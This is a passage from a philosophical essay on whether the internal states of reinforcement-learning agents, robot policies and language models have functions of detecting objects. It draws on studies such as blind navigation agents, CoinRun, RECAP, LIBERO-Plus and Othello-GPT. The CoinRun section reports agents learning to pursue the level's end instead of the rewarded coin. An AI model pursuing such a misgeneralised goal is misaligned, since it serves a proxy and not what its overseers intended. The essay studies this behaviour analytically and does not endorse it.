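In 2023 Erik Wijmans and colleagues trained agents without cameras to reach a given point in simulated houses, an extreme case of memory standing in for perception. The agents sensed only their position and heading relative to where they had started, yet they succeeded about 95 per cent of the time in houses new to them. Their memory reached back about 1,000 steps, and the researchers could decode a map of the surroundings from it. A second agent that started with the first one's final memory took a shorter route than the first between the same two points.

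These agents' observations never included walls, so they could discover a wall only by trying to move and failing. A state that tracks a wall therefore has no single proximal pattern to respond to, and the wall matters to success because it blocks the way. The second agent was itself trained to use the first agent's memory, so its shortcuts don't prove that the first agent used the map in the same way. But the memory kept little of the detours the first agent had made while exploring, as one would expect if training had preserved what helps with reaching the target.

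### Acting for the sake of later reward

Butlin breaks Dretske's later view of learning and behaviour down into three conditions:

- internal states of type R correlate with a feature E of the environment;
- the system learns to produce behaviour B when it is in an R-state;
- it learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

For example, a bird can learn to eat red pellets because they taste good. Its visual system already has a state that correlates with red pellets, and learning connects this state to pecking. Dretske would say that the state now represents red pellets and that the pecking is an action.

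Butlin objects that this makes it too easy to count as an agent. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort labelled photographs into 1,000 categories. Some of its activation patterns correlate with images of pandas, and because of that correlation, training preserved the weights that lead from these patterns to the answer "panda". So AlexNet meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

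Unlike the bird, AlexNet has no effect on which image it sees next, and its feedback gives it the correct answer. A reinforcement learner has to discover which outputs lead to situations where reward is available. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value and considers it the mark of agency. On his view, an agent produces some of its outputs because of a learning process that responds to how outputs contribute to reward over a whole episode. For example, a system that opens the cupboard in order to reach the mug is an agent.

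The requirement concerns a system's history, as in other teleosemantic work. Supervised learning could train a network to copy everything a reinforcement learner does. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because instrumental value shaped only its training data and did not affect how it learned from that data. But an agent remains one after engineers freeze its parameters, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning.

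This adds less to an account of detection functions than it may seem to, because Butlin grants that features of supervised networks also have functions, which are to bring about whatever effects led training to preserve them. Reinforcement learning differs, in his view, in giving the whole system a goal. But whether a system is an agent is a separate question from whether its reward depends on the world outside the computer. The reward for the robot in the mug-and-photograph test depends on a real mug, but the robot makes only one decision per attempt, and that decision doesn't affect its next input, so by his standard it needn't be an agent. DQN is an agent even though nothing outside a video game affects its reward.

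Dretske's third condition is more useful here. The bird's visual state correlates with pellets, but also with red light reaching the eye. Red light without a pellet would have brought no food, so the correlation with pellets, rather than the one with red light, explains why the bird learned to peck. For AlexNet, the correlation with panda *images* is enough to explain the learning, because each image came with its label regardless of what had happened to the panda.

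Instrumental learning extends the condition to steps that bring no reward themselves. If a state makes the agent open the left cupboard, the state came to do so because it correlated with a mug being inside, and opening the cupboard when it held no mug led to no later reward. On Dretske's view, the state could therefore represent a mug that the agent can't yet see. It could on Papineau's view too, because the mug's presence in the cupboard is what makes opening it succeed.

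Some reinforcement learners also have an explicit model of their environment. R-Max, for example, keeps a table of which state to expect after each action and searches ahead through it before acting. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, discusses R-Max and suggests that systems which search ahead in this way may reasonably count as acting for reasons. Anna-Mari Rusanen and colleagues make a related argument that reinforcement learning gives a representational account of action-oriented cognition, which some philosophers describe without mentioning representations. It is easy to assign content to an entry in R-Max's table, since the entry helps only if the action has the result it lists. Most agents contain no such table, and it is less obvious whether they have learned the same information in some other form.

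### Whether capable agents must have a model of their world

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision from partial information and receives a score. They imagine changing the environment by fixing or shifting the value of any variable in it, or by applying such changes at random. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain. If it still decides optimally after every change, one can reconstruct from its decisions the causal relations among all the variables that influence its score, including ones it never observes. If its decisions are slightly worse than optimal, one can reconstruct these relations approximately.

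Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had some treatment. To keep making good decisions there, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The proof has exceptions for finely tuned environments, and it requires that the best decision depends on the environment. It also covers only decisions, such as diagnoses, that affect the score without first changing the environment. This excludes the ordinary reinforcement learning loop, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to it.

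*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) is about agents that do act, pursuing goals such as "eventually reach this state, then take this action", including goals that offer a choice between two such sequences. The proof uses the agent's choices to estimate probabilities in its environment. Suppose a sticky cupboard door opens with probability 0.7 when the agent pulls it. Before pulling it ten times, the agent must choose whether to aim for at most k openings or more than k. The best choice is "more than k" for every k up to 6, since the probability of more than six openings is about 0.65. From 7 upwards it is "at most k", since the probability of at most seven openings is about 0.62. Somebody who has never seen the door can therefore infer from the point at which the agent switches that the door opens with a probability of about 0.7.

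In general, let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and let P̂ be the estimate one can extract in this way. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible, as a proportion. For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.22 when n is 11 and about 0.07 when n is 101.

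The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent also has to observe the whole state and choose its actions without randomness. Richens and colleagues show that the result does not extend to agents that care only about the very next state, because such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

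They also tested a version of the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to it. Still, as the agent learned to handle longer goals, the average error of the extracted model fell at about the rate the theorem would predict.

Much of this doesn't apply to a typical game-playing agent, which has one goal. DQN had to train on each Atari game separately and lost its ability to play one game when it learned another. But language-instructed agents, and robots that people ask to do many things, are closer to the agents the theorem describes.

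For content, the main difficulty is that the theorem assumes the agent observes the state completely. The mathematics is the same whether "state" means the arrangement of the kitchen or the pixel array. On the first reading, the agent already has the kitchen as its input, and nobody has explained how it gets from pixels to mugs. On the second, the extracted model describes how pixel arrays follow one another.

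Cifuentes drops this assumption and shows that even if every state looks exactly the same to the agent, an agent that does well on the relevant goals must still have the information needed to reconstruct the hidden probabilities. This is because the goals concern the real states. The agent has to bet on either a likely hidden outcome or an unlikely one, and it can succeed without ever being able to tell that it has. When the goals concern only observations, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. The theorems therefore show that agents have information about distal things in cases where those things already determine success, and a teleosemanticist would also look at what determines success.

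The theorems also don't depend on the policy's history, so one could extract the same model from an accidental copy of the policy, and on the standard theories nothing in that copy would have a function. Richens and colleagues add that they have shown only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The model might be spread over the entire policy, with no single state that tracks the mug. The theorems can still serve as a premise in an argument about function. If training rewarded an agent for succeeding at many long tasks, and no agent can succeed at them without certain information, then that information very probably helps explain why training kept the states that carry it.

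### A name learned from a single exposure

Agents that follow instructions show more concretely what reward can select for. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), agents learned words by acting on instructions in a simulated space. They showed no sign of having learned a word until they had made thousands of attempts, and they spent much of the early training learning to see and move. Agents that already knew just the words "ball" and "tv" learned new words notably faster than agents that started from nothing.

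The agent in *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (2020) can learn a new name from a single exposure. It encounters an unfamiliar object together with a made-up name, and later in the same attempt receives an instruction that uses the name. It receives raw pixels, acts by moving, and earns a reward if it fetches the right object. It also does better than chance when the instruction requires a different object of the same kind, such as a second chair after it learned the name from the first.

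The link between name and object lasts for one attempt and is stored in the agent's memory, not in its parameters. Nothing selected that link, because it had never existed before. Any function it has must come from the mechanism that produced it, as Millikan describes for new traits. Shea's objection that derived functions can be very unspecific seems less of a problem here. Training kept this mechanism because it stored which object went with which name, and the agent earned its reward by going to that object. The function of any new link would then be to connect the name with the object present when the agent learned the name.

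However, the agent's ability to learn from one exposure depends on an external memory and additional training to make predictions, as well as on reward. Its states may therefore track some things because doing so helped with prediction, which raises the same doubts as the video models did. But the reward for fetching still explains why a link between name and object controls where the agent goes.

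### The coin at the end of the level

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that an agent can learn to pursue something other than what it is rewarded for. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps from left to right and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past it to the end of the level.

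The reward had always depended on the coin, since reaching the end of a level with no coin there would have earned nothing. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so a policy of going for the coin had no advantage over a policy of going to that end. The training levels included nothing equivalent to the photographs in the mug-and-photograph test. Putting the coin somewhere else in even a small share of them made the failure much less common, as expected, since the two policies then earned different rewards.

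The theories disagree about CoinRun as they do about the mug and the photograph. On Papineau's or Millikan's theory, the state that sends the character to the right can represent the coin as being there, so the state is wrong when the coin is elsewhere. On Neander's theory, if the coin isn't among the screen features that trigger the state, the state represents something about the level's layout and is still correct when the coin is elsewhere.

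It seems strained to say that an agent that runs straight past a visible coin falsely believes the coin is further on. A consumer-based theory doesn't have to attribute anything as rich as a belief, but it still counts the state as misrepresenting the coin, even if no part of the network has ever responded to coins. A theory that requires a *detection* function, as defined at the start, gives a more cautious result, because training can't have given a state the function of responding to coins if no state ever responded to them.

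### Detecting the object or detecting what pays

In CoinRun, the coin and a place were competing candidates for what the agent's states have the function of detecting. A more general objection is that, whatever the object, the states may have only the function of detecting whatever increases the reward. Training changes the parameters in response to a number, regardless of what produced it. Suppose the agent has to put the mug by the sink, and the program gives a reward of 1 whenever a pressure plate there goes down. A brick on the plate would earn the same reward, so perhaps the mug just happened to be what increased the reward in training.

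The reward comes after the action, and many agents never receive it as an input at all, so the internal state that guides the action can't be a response to it. The state can at most predict reward, which it does by responding to things that help bring reward about, such as a mug. An estimate like Q(s, a) probably does represent how much reward to expect, because that is its role in the system. But the network can compute this estimate from other states that represent other things.

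The difference between detecting an object and detecting reward is clearer in agents with several goals. Imagine that a mug and a book are always in view, and that the instruction is "fetch the mug" in half the attempts and "fetch the book" in the other half. Going to the mug earns 1 under the first instruction and 0 under the second. A state that indicated only where the reward was would have to switch from one object to the other when the instruction changed. The mug activation stays with the mug, and the rest of the network combines it with the instruction. It correlates with the mug under both instructions, and it helps to earn reward under both because the agent also has to identify the object to avoid. This argument is much weaker for an agent with one fixed goal. In a game where points come only from coins, a state for "coin" and a state for "worth points" would do the same job.

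The objection about the pressure plate is harder to dismiss. It raises the distality problem on the output side, because the mug affects the plate and the plate affects the reward number. Shea holds that getting the grape is a direct explanation of why the macaque's behaviour persists, even though its brain also learns through an internal signal. By the same reasoning, training could have stabilised getting the mug to the sink, with the plate and the number as parts of the learning mechanism. That is reasonable as long as mugs were what pressed the plate. If bricks often pressed it during training, the agent had no need to tell mugs from bricks, and the objector is right about that agent.

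Even then, the objector has only replaced one distal thing with another, since a pressed plate is out in the room just as a mug is. The objector can replace the mug with the agent's own input only if the program computes the reward from the images the agent receives, for example with a classifier that checks whether the last image shows a mug by the sink. The same pixels then always earn the same reward, whether they come from a mug or a good picture of one.

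### Objects that exist only in a program

The coin in CoinRun and the walls in the blind agents' houses exist only in a computer. A simulated mug is a set of stored numbers for position, shape and colour, which the program uses to draw the images and calculate the reward. One might conclude that an agent trained in a simulator has never had anything distal to detect.

That conclusion confuses being distal with being physical. A real mug is distal because of its place in a causal chain that leads to the camera, where one mug can produce many different images. The stored numbers have the same place in the simulator. They stay the same while the agent moves around and the images change, they determine what happens when the gripper closes, and the agent can access them only through the images. An agent that tracks them has solved the same kind of problem as one that tracks a real mug.

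So the states of such an agent can plausibly have the function of detecting something beyond their input, namely states of a program. An Atari agent seems to detect nothing further, because the ball in its game exists only in the program. This is less odd than it sounds, since people readily say the same of older programs. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe SHRDLU, a 1968 program that took instructions about virtual blocks, and people readily say that its word "block" refers to those virtual blocks. SHRDLU's programmer set by hand what words like "block" and "red" corresponded to. In a reinforcement learner, the connection comes from a history of success and failure with virtual objects, which is a better basis by teleosemantic standards.

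When a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot, its mug activation rises in front of a real mug and the gripper closes on it. But real mugs played no part in the history that gave the activation its function, except through their influence on whoever designed the simulated ones. Taken strictly, a selected-effects theory implies that the activation is responding to the wrong thing, much as a toad's cells do when the toad sees cardboard, even though the robot has grasped a mug.

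One could avoid this by saying that the function was always to detect a certain shape, which real and simulated mugs share. But a simulated mug has a shape only in the sense that its numbers describe one, and it isn't clear that describing a shape counts as having it. One could also appeal to the designers, who meant the policy for real mugs, but Shea's reason for setting designed functions aside would apply here too. It may be simplest to accept that the robot's first successful grasp of a real mug is luck, though training prepared the robot for it, and that its states get the function of detecting real mugs only if success with real mugs goes on to shape them.

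## Robot policies trained on demonstrations and on physical success

Picking up real mugs can give a network's states the function of detecting mugs only if what happens to the mugs affects the network's training. Putting a network in a robot doesn't guarantee this, and people describe very different systems as embodied. In some robots, a language model plans what to do and never trains on the results. In others, a network learns to copy recorded movements. In still others, the network also learns from whether the robot's own attempts succeeded.

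| What the network does | Input | What the training signal depends on | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for a robot | An instruction in words | Nothing that the robot does | None in the language model |
| Copies recorded actions | Camera images, joint positions and an instruction | Whether the network's action matches the recorded one | The vision-language model and the part that produces movements |
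| Learns from the robot's attempts | The same, plus a label for how well an action worked | Whether the action matches one from a demonstration or an earlier attempt, and how the attempts turned out | The same, plus a separate network that predicts success |

The last two rows describe recent models from the company Physical Intelligence. Other developers' models differ in the details.

### A planner that never learns from the robot

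In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, the language model only plans. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it as breaking a request into a sequence of basic behaviours, which the robot carries out through separate low-level control. Asked for a mug, the model might produce "go to the table", "pick up the mug" and "bring it to the person". If the gripper misses the mug, none of the model's parameters change.

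Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot adds nothing to the language model's grounding. This seems to follow for anyone who ties a representation's content to its training history, because the activation behind the word "mug" has the same training history after a thousand grasps as before the first.

On Papineau's theory, a signal's content depends on what its consumer does with it. The consumer of the plan "pick up the mug" is a controller that picks up mugs, so the plan might be about mugs when it serves as a message inside the robot, even if no state inside the language model gains a new function. But the plan would be an instruction and not a report, so this wouldn't give the language model the function of detecting anything.

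### Copying recorded actions

As Lee (2026) explains in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, RT-2, which Google announced in 2023, is a multimodal language model that Google trained to output robot actions directly. Engineers call a model that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions a vision-language-action model. Other examples are OpenVLA, Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series.

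Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent member of that series. It has about 5 billion parameters, of which 4 billion come from the vision-language model Gemma 3 and 860 million belong to an "action expert" that produces the movements. A training step goes roughly as follows:

1. The training program takes a moment from a recording, with the recent camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "open the fridge door".
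2. The network produces a short series of movement commands.
3. The program compares these with the commands in the recording.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the recorded commands more probable.

The loss is approximately

−log p(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ | oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ, C)

where aₜ to aₜ₊ₕ are the recorded commands, oₜ₋ₖ to oₜ are the recent observations, and C is the instruction and any other context. The program stops the action expert's errors from changing the vision-language part, but that part learns to predict the same movements in the form of tokens. Recorded actions therefore shape both parts, unlike in systems such as Flamingo, where the language model stays frozen.

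Coelho Mollo and Millière treat such models differently from SayCan. They argue that training on robot control selects for states that carry information about the world, because this information improves performance on physical tasks. This selection, they argue, plausibly gives those states functions tied to physical success. In a later post about Gemini Robotics and the π series, they write that training preserves some states because of their role in choosing actions that "make the world come out a certain way".

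The imitation loss measures how closely the network's action matches the demonstrator's, not whether the action succeeds. Suppose a demonstrator moves the gripper three centimetres to the left and closes it on a mug. The loss for this moment would be the same if the mug had slipped out a second later. If the network outputs a grasp on the handle when the demonstrator gripped the rim, the loss is high, even if both grasps would have lifted the mug.

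A low loss also doesn't guarantee success. If a policy makes an unrecoverable mistake at one step in a hundred, on average, it completes a 100-step task only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, note that compounding errors are a known problem for imitation learning and that a policy trained this way can at best perform as well as its demonstrations.

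Copying actions makes the training signal depend on more facts about a mug than copying captions does. A mug 8 centimetres wide and another 12 centimetres wide can look equally wide to the camera if the larger one is farther away. Both might have the caption "a mug", but a demonstrator has to open the gripper wider for the larger one. To predict how far the gripper should open, the network has to use clues to the mug's distance to work out its real width. This ability is called size constancy. Training on captions seldom rewards it, and on Schulte's theory it would count in favour of the network representing the mug.

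The demonstrator's knowledge matters much as the caption writer's did. Someone standing beside the robot would see that a photograph of a mug is flat and wouldn't reach for it, so swapping the mug for the photograph would change the recorded action. Someone steering the robot remotely through its cameras might reach for the photograph too, and then the recording would differ from one made with a real mug only once the gripper touched the paper.

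### Whether choosing successful demonstrations is enough

Defenders of imitation can reply that engineers choose demonstrations because they succeeded. Suppose the engineers record 100 attempts at lifting a mug and delete the 20 in which it fell. If they had kept only the 20 failures, the robot would have learned to drop mugs. Each of the 80 recordings they kept is in the training set because the lift succeeded, so physical success helps explain why the network has the states it has.

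So the training does depend on physical outcomes, but the demonstrators achieved the successes. No activation in the network helped to lift any of the 80 mugs, so lifting mugs doesn't explain why the mug activation is there. Training kept that activation because it helped the network match the recordings, and would have done so whatever the engineers' reason for choosing those recordings. This resembles Shea's case of a person who picks up a behaviour only by watching others and so hasn't acquired it through feedback.

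Millikan's original theory gives the reply more support, because it explains functions by copying. The robot's grasp copies the demonstrators' grasps, which the engineers kept because they lifted mugs, so the robot's grasp plausibly has the function of lifting mugs. The mug activation isn't copied from the demonstrators, because the recordings contain their movements but not their brain states. But on Millikan's theory, as on Papineau's, a state can represent whatever must be true for its consumer to succeed. If the part of the network that produces the grasp has the function of lifting mugs, the activation that guides it can represent a mug in front of the gripper.

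Filtering the recordings by success need not depend on the engineers' intentions, which matters because Shea sets aside functions that depend on what designers have in mind. A scale under the mug could filter the recordings automatically, and the ones kept would still be there because the mug went up. The earlier objection, that the network's own states contributed nothing to those successes, is stronger. Choosing good data can therefore give the robot's movements a function, and consumer-based theories can extend this function to the states behind them. Theories that require each state to have contributed to past successes are harder to satisfy.

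Some developers now train on failed attempts as well as successful ones. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on both, with labels for speed, for quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and for whether the robot made a mistake in a given stretch of movement. The network learns to reproduce a fumbled grasp when the label indicates a mistake and a clean one when it doesn't. When operators run the robot, they can ask for high quality and no mistakes.

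In this training, a state that helps reproduce a fumble lowers the loss just as much as one that helps reproduce a good grasp, which undermines the claim that π0.7 learned only from what worked. However, the labels also distinguish mistakes from successes, a contrast that is missing from data containing only successes. If the mug is five centimetres to the left, a movement of five centimetres goes with "no mistake" and a movement of three might go with "mistake". To use the labels well, the network has to relate the movement to the mug's position.

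### Training on the robot's own attempts

Filtering means something different when the recordings show the network's own attempts. Take the policy gradient formula for reinforcement learning, give a reward of 1 at the end if the robot lifts the mug and 0 if it doesn't, and set the baseline b to 0. The formula becomes

g = E[ S Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

where S is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. This is also the direction in which imitation training would move the parameters if it copied the successful attempts and ignored the others. Imitating one's own successes is therefore a simple form of reinforcement learning. The formula doesn't distinguish it from imitating other people's successes, but the history does, because the network's own states helped produce the attempts that the program kept.

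Physical Intelligence's method, called RECAP, uses failures as well. Amin and colleagues describe a cycle that works like this:

1. The robot attempts the task. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the images and the instruction how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts get a very low value.
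3. The program uses these predictions to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better things went than expected.
4. The policy trains on all the recorded actions. Its input includes the words "Advantage: positive" if the advantage was above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Human corrections always count as positive.

In use, the policy receives the positive label and produces the kind of action that went with it.

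The advantage is

A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

where V is the value function's estimate and each step before the end costs a reward of −1. Suppose the robot is reaching for a mug and V is −40, meaning that about 40 steps remain. Ten steps later the mug is in the gripper and V is −20. The advantage is −10 − 20 + 40 = 10, so the movement saved about ten steps. If the mug had rolled away and V had fallen to −60, the advantage would have been −30.

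The policy's own loss is still an imitation loss, which measures how well the policy reproduces a recorded action, given the label. Physical success affects what the value function learns, and therefore which actions get the positive label. Swapping the mug for a photograph could affect training in this way, provided the people labelling the attempts can tell the difference.

RECAP also complicates the idea that training keeps whatever worked. Each round starts again from the pre-trained network and trains it on all the recordings so far, instead of continuing with the network that made the latest attempts. Amin and colleagues found this useful for avoiding drift. If an activation in the first network helped it fold shirts, the next network doesn't inherit the weight changes that produced that activation. It develops its own states while learning to reproduce the first network's actions.

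Garson requires that items persist because of what they did. This training does not fit that requirement well, because the program discards the changes that succeeded and keeps only recordings of their effects. Millikan's appeal to copying fits better, because later networks copy earlier networks' actions according to how those actions turned out. Shea's account also seems to apply if the successive networks count as one system that learns from feedback.

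Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, doubts that any of this distinguishes a trained robot from a PID controller, the kind of simple feedback device that keeps an oven at a set temperature. Engineers adjust a controller's settings until it guides behaviour successfully, and a person judges what counts as success for both the controller and the robot. A teleosemanticist could accept the comparison and say that the controller's reading has the function of indicating temperature, just as some accept that bacteria have representations.

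Human judgement is more of a problem for RECAP. If a shirt looks neatly folded from above but is crumpled underneath, a person may label the attempt a success, and training will then favour shirts that look folded. The policy need not be detecting only the person's approval, since the person is part of the feedback, as the pressure plate was for the simulated mug. But the labels can give the policy's states the function of detecting folded shirts only to the extent that the labels depend on whether the shirts are folded.

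### How much physical outcomes improve performance

Amin and colleagues report that training with RECAP on data from the robot roughly halved the failure rate for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and more than doubled successful completions per hour. Some of the data included human corrections. For T-shirts and shorts, they used only autonomous attempts, collecting 300 in each of two rounds, and completions per hour rose by about 50 per cent.

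Another experiment tested whether the method could remove a particular mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no further demonstrations or corrections, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The outcome label separated collar-up from collar-down, so the training signal depended directly on which way the collar faced. But the robot always started with the same shirt lying flat in the same way, so it could have succeeded by learning a better sequence of movements, without getting any better at detecting the collar.

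*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) separates the contributions of human corrections and the robots' own experience more clearly. The study used up to 96 robots and five tasks, and its mean success rates were:

| Training | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 36.3% |
| Adding human corrections | 81.0% |
| Adding the fleet's own experience, with no further corrections | 97.3% |

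Human corrections account for most of the improvement. The network still copies them, but they also depend on outcomes, because a person takes over when the robot is going wrong. They therefore cover situations that result from the robot's mistakes and that ordinary demonstrations may never include. The last stage cut the failure rate from 19.0 to 2.7 per cent, and the final policies beat the human operators in the study by an average of 16.7 points. Copying human actions alone would be unlikely to produce that lead, but greater precision could produce it without any change in what the network detects.

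*Learning While Deploying* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve a single general policy from the experience of a fleet of robots doing varied real-world tasks. It notes that earlier robots could also learn difficult manipulation quickly from physical interaction, but often with a separate policy trained from scratch for each task. One fixed sequence of movements is less likely to earn the reward as tasks and settings become more varied.

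A robot's good performance doesn't show whether its network learned from its own attempts. π0.7 learned partly from recordings of policies trained with reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company says π0.7 matches the specialised RECAP policies at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. This is close to Butlin's example of a supervised network that copies a reinforcement learner. On a historical theory, π0.7's states could differ in function from the RECAP policies' states even where the robots behave alike.

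### Moving the camera, the light and the object

A policy that detects a mug should still find it when somebody moves it or changes the lighting. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes changes like these to LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. It tests ten models, and the table shows the success rates (in per cent) for five. OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version of OpenVLA, and RIPT-VLA's training included reinforcement learning.

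| Model | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Lighting changed | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 87.9 | 76.5 |

The camera results, in which the object and the arm stay where they were, could mean that these models track pixel layouts. But a network that recognises the object could also miss it, if it had learned to convert image positions into movements for only one camera position. People who put on prism glasses that shift everything sideways also miss what they reach for at first, even though they can see it. The failures do, however, count against the view that a state represents where the object is in relation to the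 robot, because such a state should stay the same when only the camera moves.

Changing the arm's starting position without moving the object or the camera cut π0's success rate from 94.2 to 6.6 per cent. A failure to detect the object is unlikely to explain this drop. Fei and colleagues suggest that some of the models have memorised movements and make little use of visual input while carrying them out.

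Moving the object is the best test of the three, because a policy that tracks the object should follow it to its new position. Fei and colleagues tested this separately from adding other objects to the scene. Extra objects made little difference to five of the models, including π0 and RIPT-VLA, but these models succeeded far less often when the target was somewhere new. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the target usually was instead of what it was. Consumer-based theories and Neander's would differ on what such a state represents, as they did on the coin in CoinRun.

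Changing the instruction exposed a similar weakness. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, success fell nearly to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one. If the scene nearly always reveals which task the demonstrator did, the imitation loss does little to train the network to use the words or to form separate states for soup and sauce. An agent needs those separate states when people ask for different things in the same scene.

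The models use their cameras, since their success rate fell to almost zero when every image was blacked out. When only the outside camera was blacked out, three models still succeeded 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of the time using the camera on the robot's wrist. So these policies have two partly independent ways of responding to the same object, a modest version of what Dretske wanted for the rattlesnake.

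Reinforcement learning made almost no difference to robustness. RIPT-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT scored within about two points of each other in every column. One would expect this from CoinRun if the objects stayed in their usual positions during training.

More varied demonstrations made much more difference. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful recordings with greater variety, and its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. Across all the changes, its success rate rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent, but when the arm started in a different position, it rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent. The extra recordings came from the same automated process as the test scenes, so they prepared the model unusually well for the tests. But the improvement came from imitation, and it supports Balthazar's view that the history itself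 has to contain the variation.

The worst of these results are already out of date. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a model that succeeded on 96.75 per cent of the standard LIBERO attempts and, with no further training, on 80.03 per cent of the altered ones. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its own model, trained on the standard demonstrations, succeeded on 98.2 per cent of the standard attempts and 87.8 per cent of the altered ones. That model reached 96.2 per cent when the arm started elsewhere, so memorised movements can't explain its success as well as they explained π0's. But ΔWAM's method doesn't by itself handle changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of objects, which matter most for judging whether a policy tracks objects.

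π0.7 folded T-shirts successfully 80 per cent of the time on a real industrial robot for which its developer had collected no folding data, according to company figures reported by The Decoder. Movements memorised for another robot's arms would probably not transfer so well, so the network seems to have learned something more general about folding shirts.

The company's other main example is more doubtful. With step-by-step instructions from a person, π0.7 put a sweet potato into an air fryer. The team found only two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with some footage of a different robot arm. But The Decoder notes that this arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very similar to the supposedly new task. That weakens the claim that the model combined old skills in a new way. However, the footage may help the case that the model has a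 state with the function of detecting air-fryer drawers, because training can't have selected such a state unless the data included some of these drawers.

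## Language models trained on text and then rewarded by people, tests and tools

A chatbot's training can depend on outcomes even without a camera or a gripper. Developers first train it to predict text, then usually reward it for answers that people prefer, for solutions that pass an automatic check, or for completing tasks on a computer. These rewards depend on quite different things. Some philosophers think that learning to predict text, even before any rewards, can give internal states functions that extend beyond text.

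### Tracking the world as a means of predicting text

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a language model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token, and success at this depends only on the text. Ultimate functions are broader things the model does by predicting tokens, such as describing a situation accurately or solving a problem. These functions can be world-involving, meaning that success at them depends on the world outside the text.

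A state in a language model could have the function of tracking a situation because that helps the model predict how a text about it continues. Similarly, heart valves have the function of stopping blood from flowing backwards because that helps the heart to pump. It is harder to defend the claim that a model tracks the world by predicting text, as the heart pumps blood by contracting. Natural selection favoured contraction because it moved blood, whereas the prediction loss measures only how well the model predicts tokens. An accurate description lowers that loss only if the recorded text is accurate too.

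The model would also need a causal connection to the situation, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an indirect one is enough. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any and learned about it from others. On this view, a language model is one more link in the same chain of testimony. This answers the worry that the model's connection to the world is too indirect, but not Butlin's worry that training kept the model's states only because they tracked words.

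### What Othello-GPT tracks

The best evidence that text prediction can select for more than word patterns is a 2023 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues of Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. A disc can therefore change colour many times, but these changes don't appear in the list of moves. The network received sequences like "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or the board, and learned to give high probabilities to legal moves.

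The researchers trained probes to read the contents of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about a quarter for probes of a network with random weights. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out, this doesn't show that the network itself keeps track of the board, because a probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from that.

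Li and colleagues therefore intervened:

1. They gave the network a list of moves and chose one disc on the resulting board.
2. They changed the network's activations until the probe reported that this disc had flipped, while leaving the list of moves alone.
3. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

Changing the activations reduced the average number of errors in the predictions, measured against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. So the rest of the network uses these activations to work out which moves are legal.

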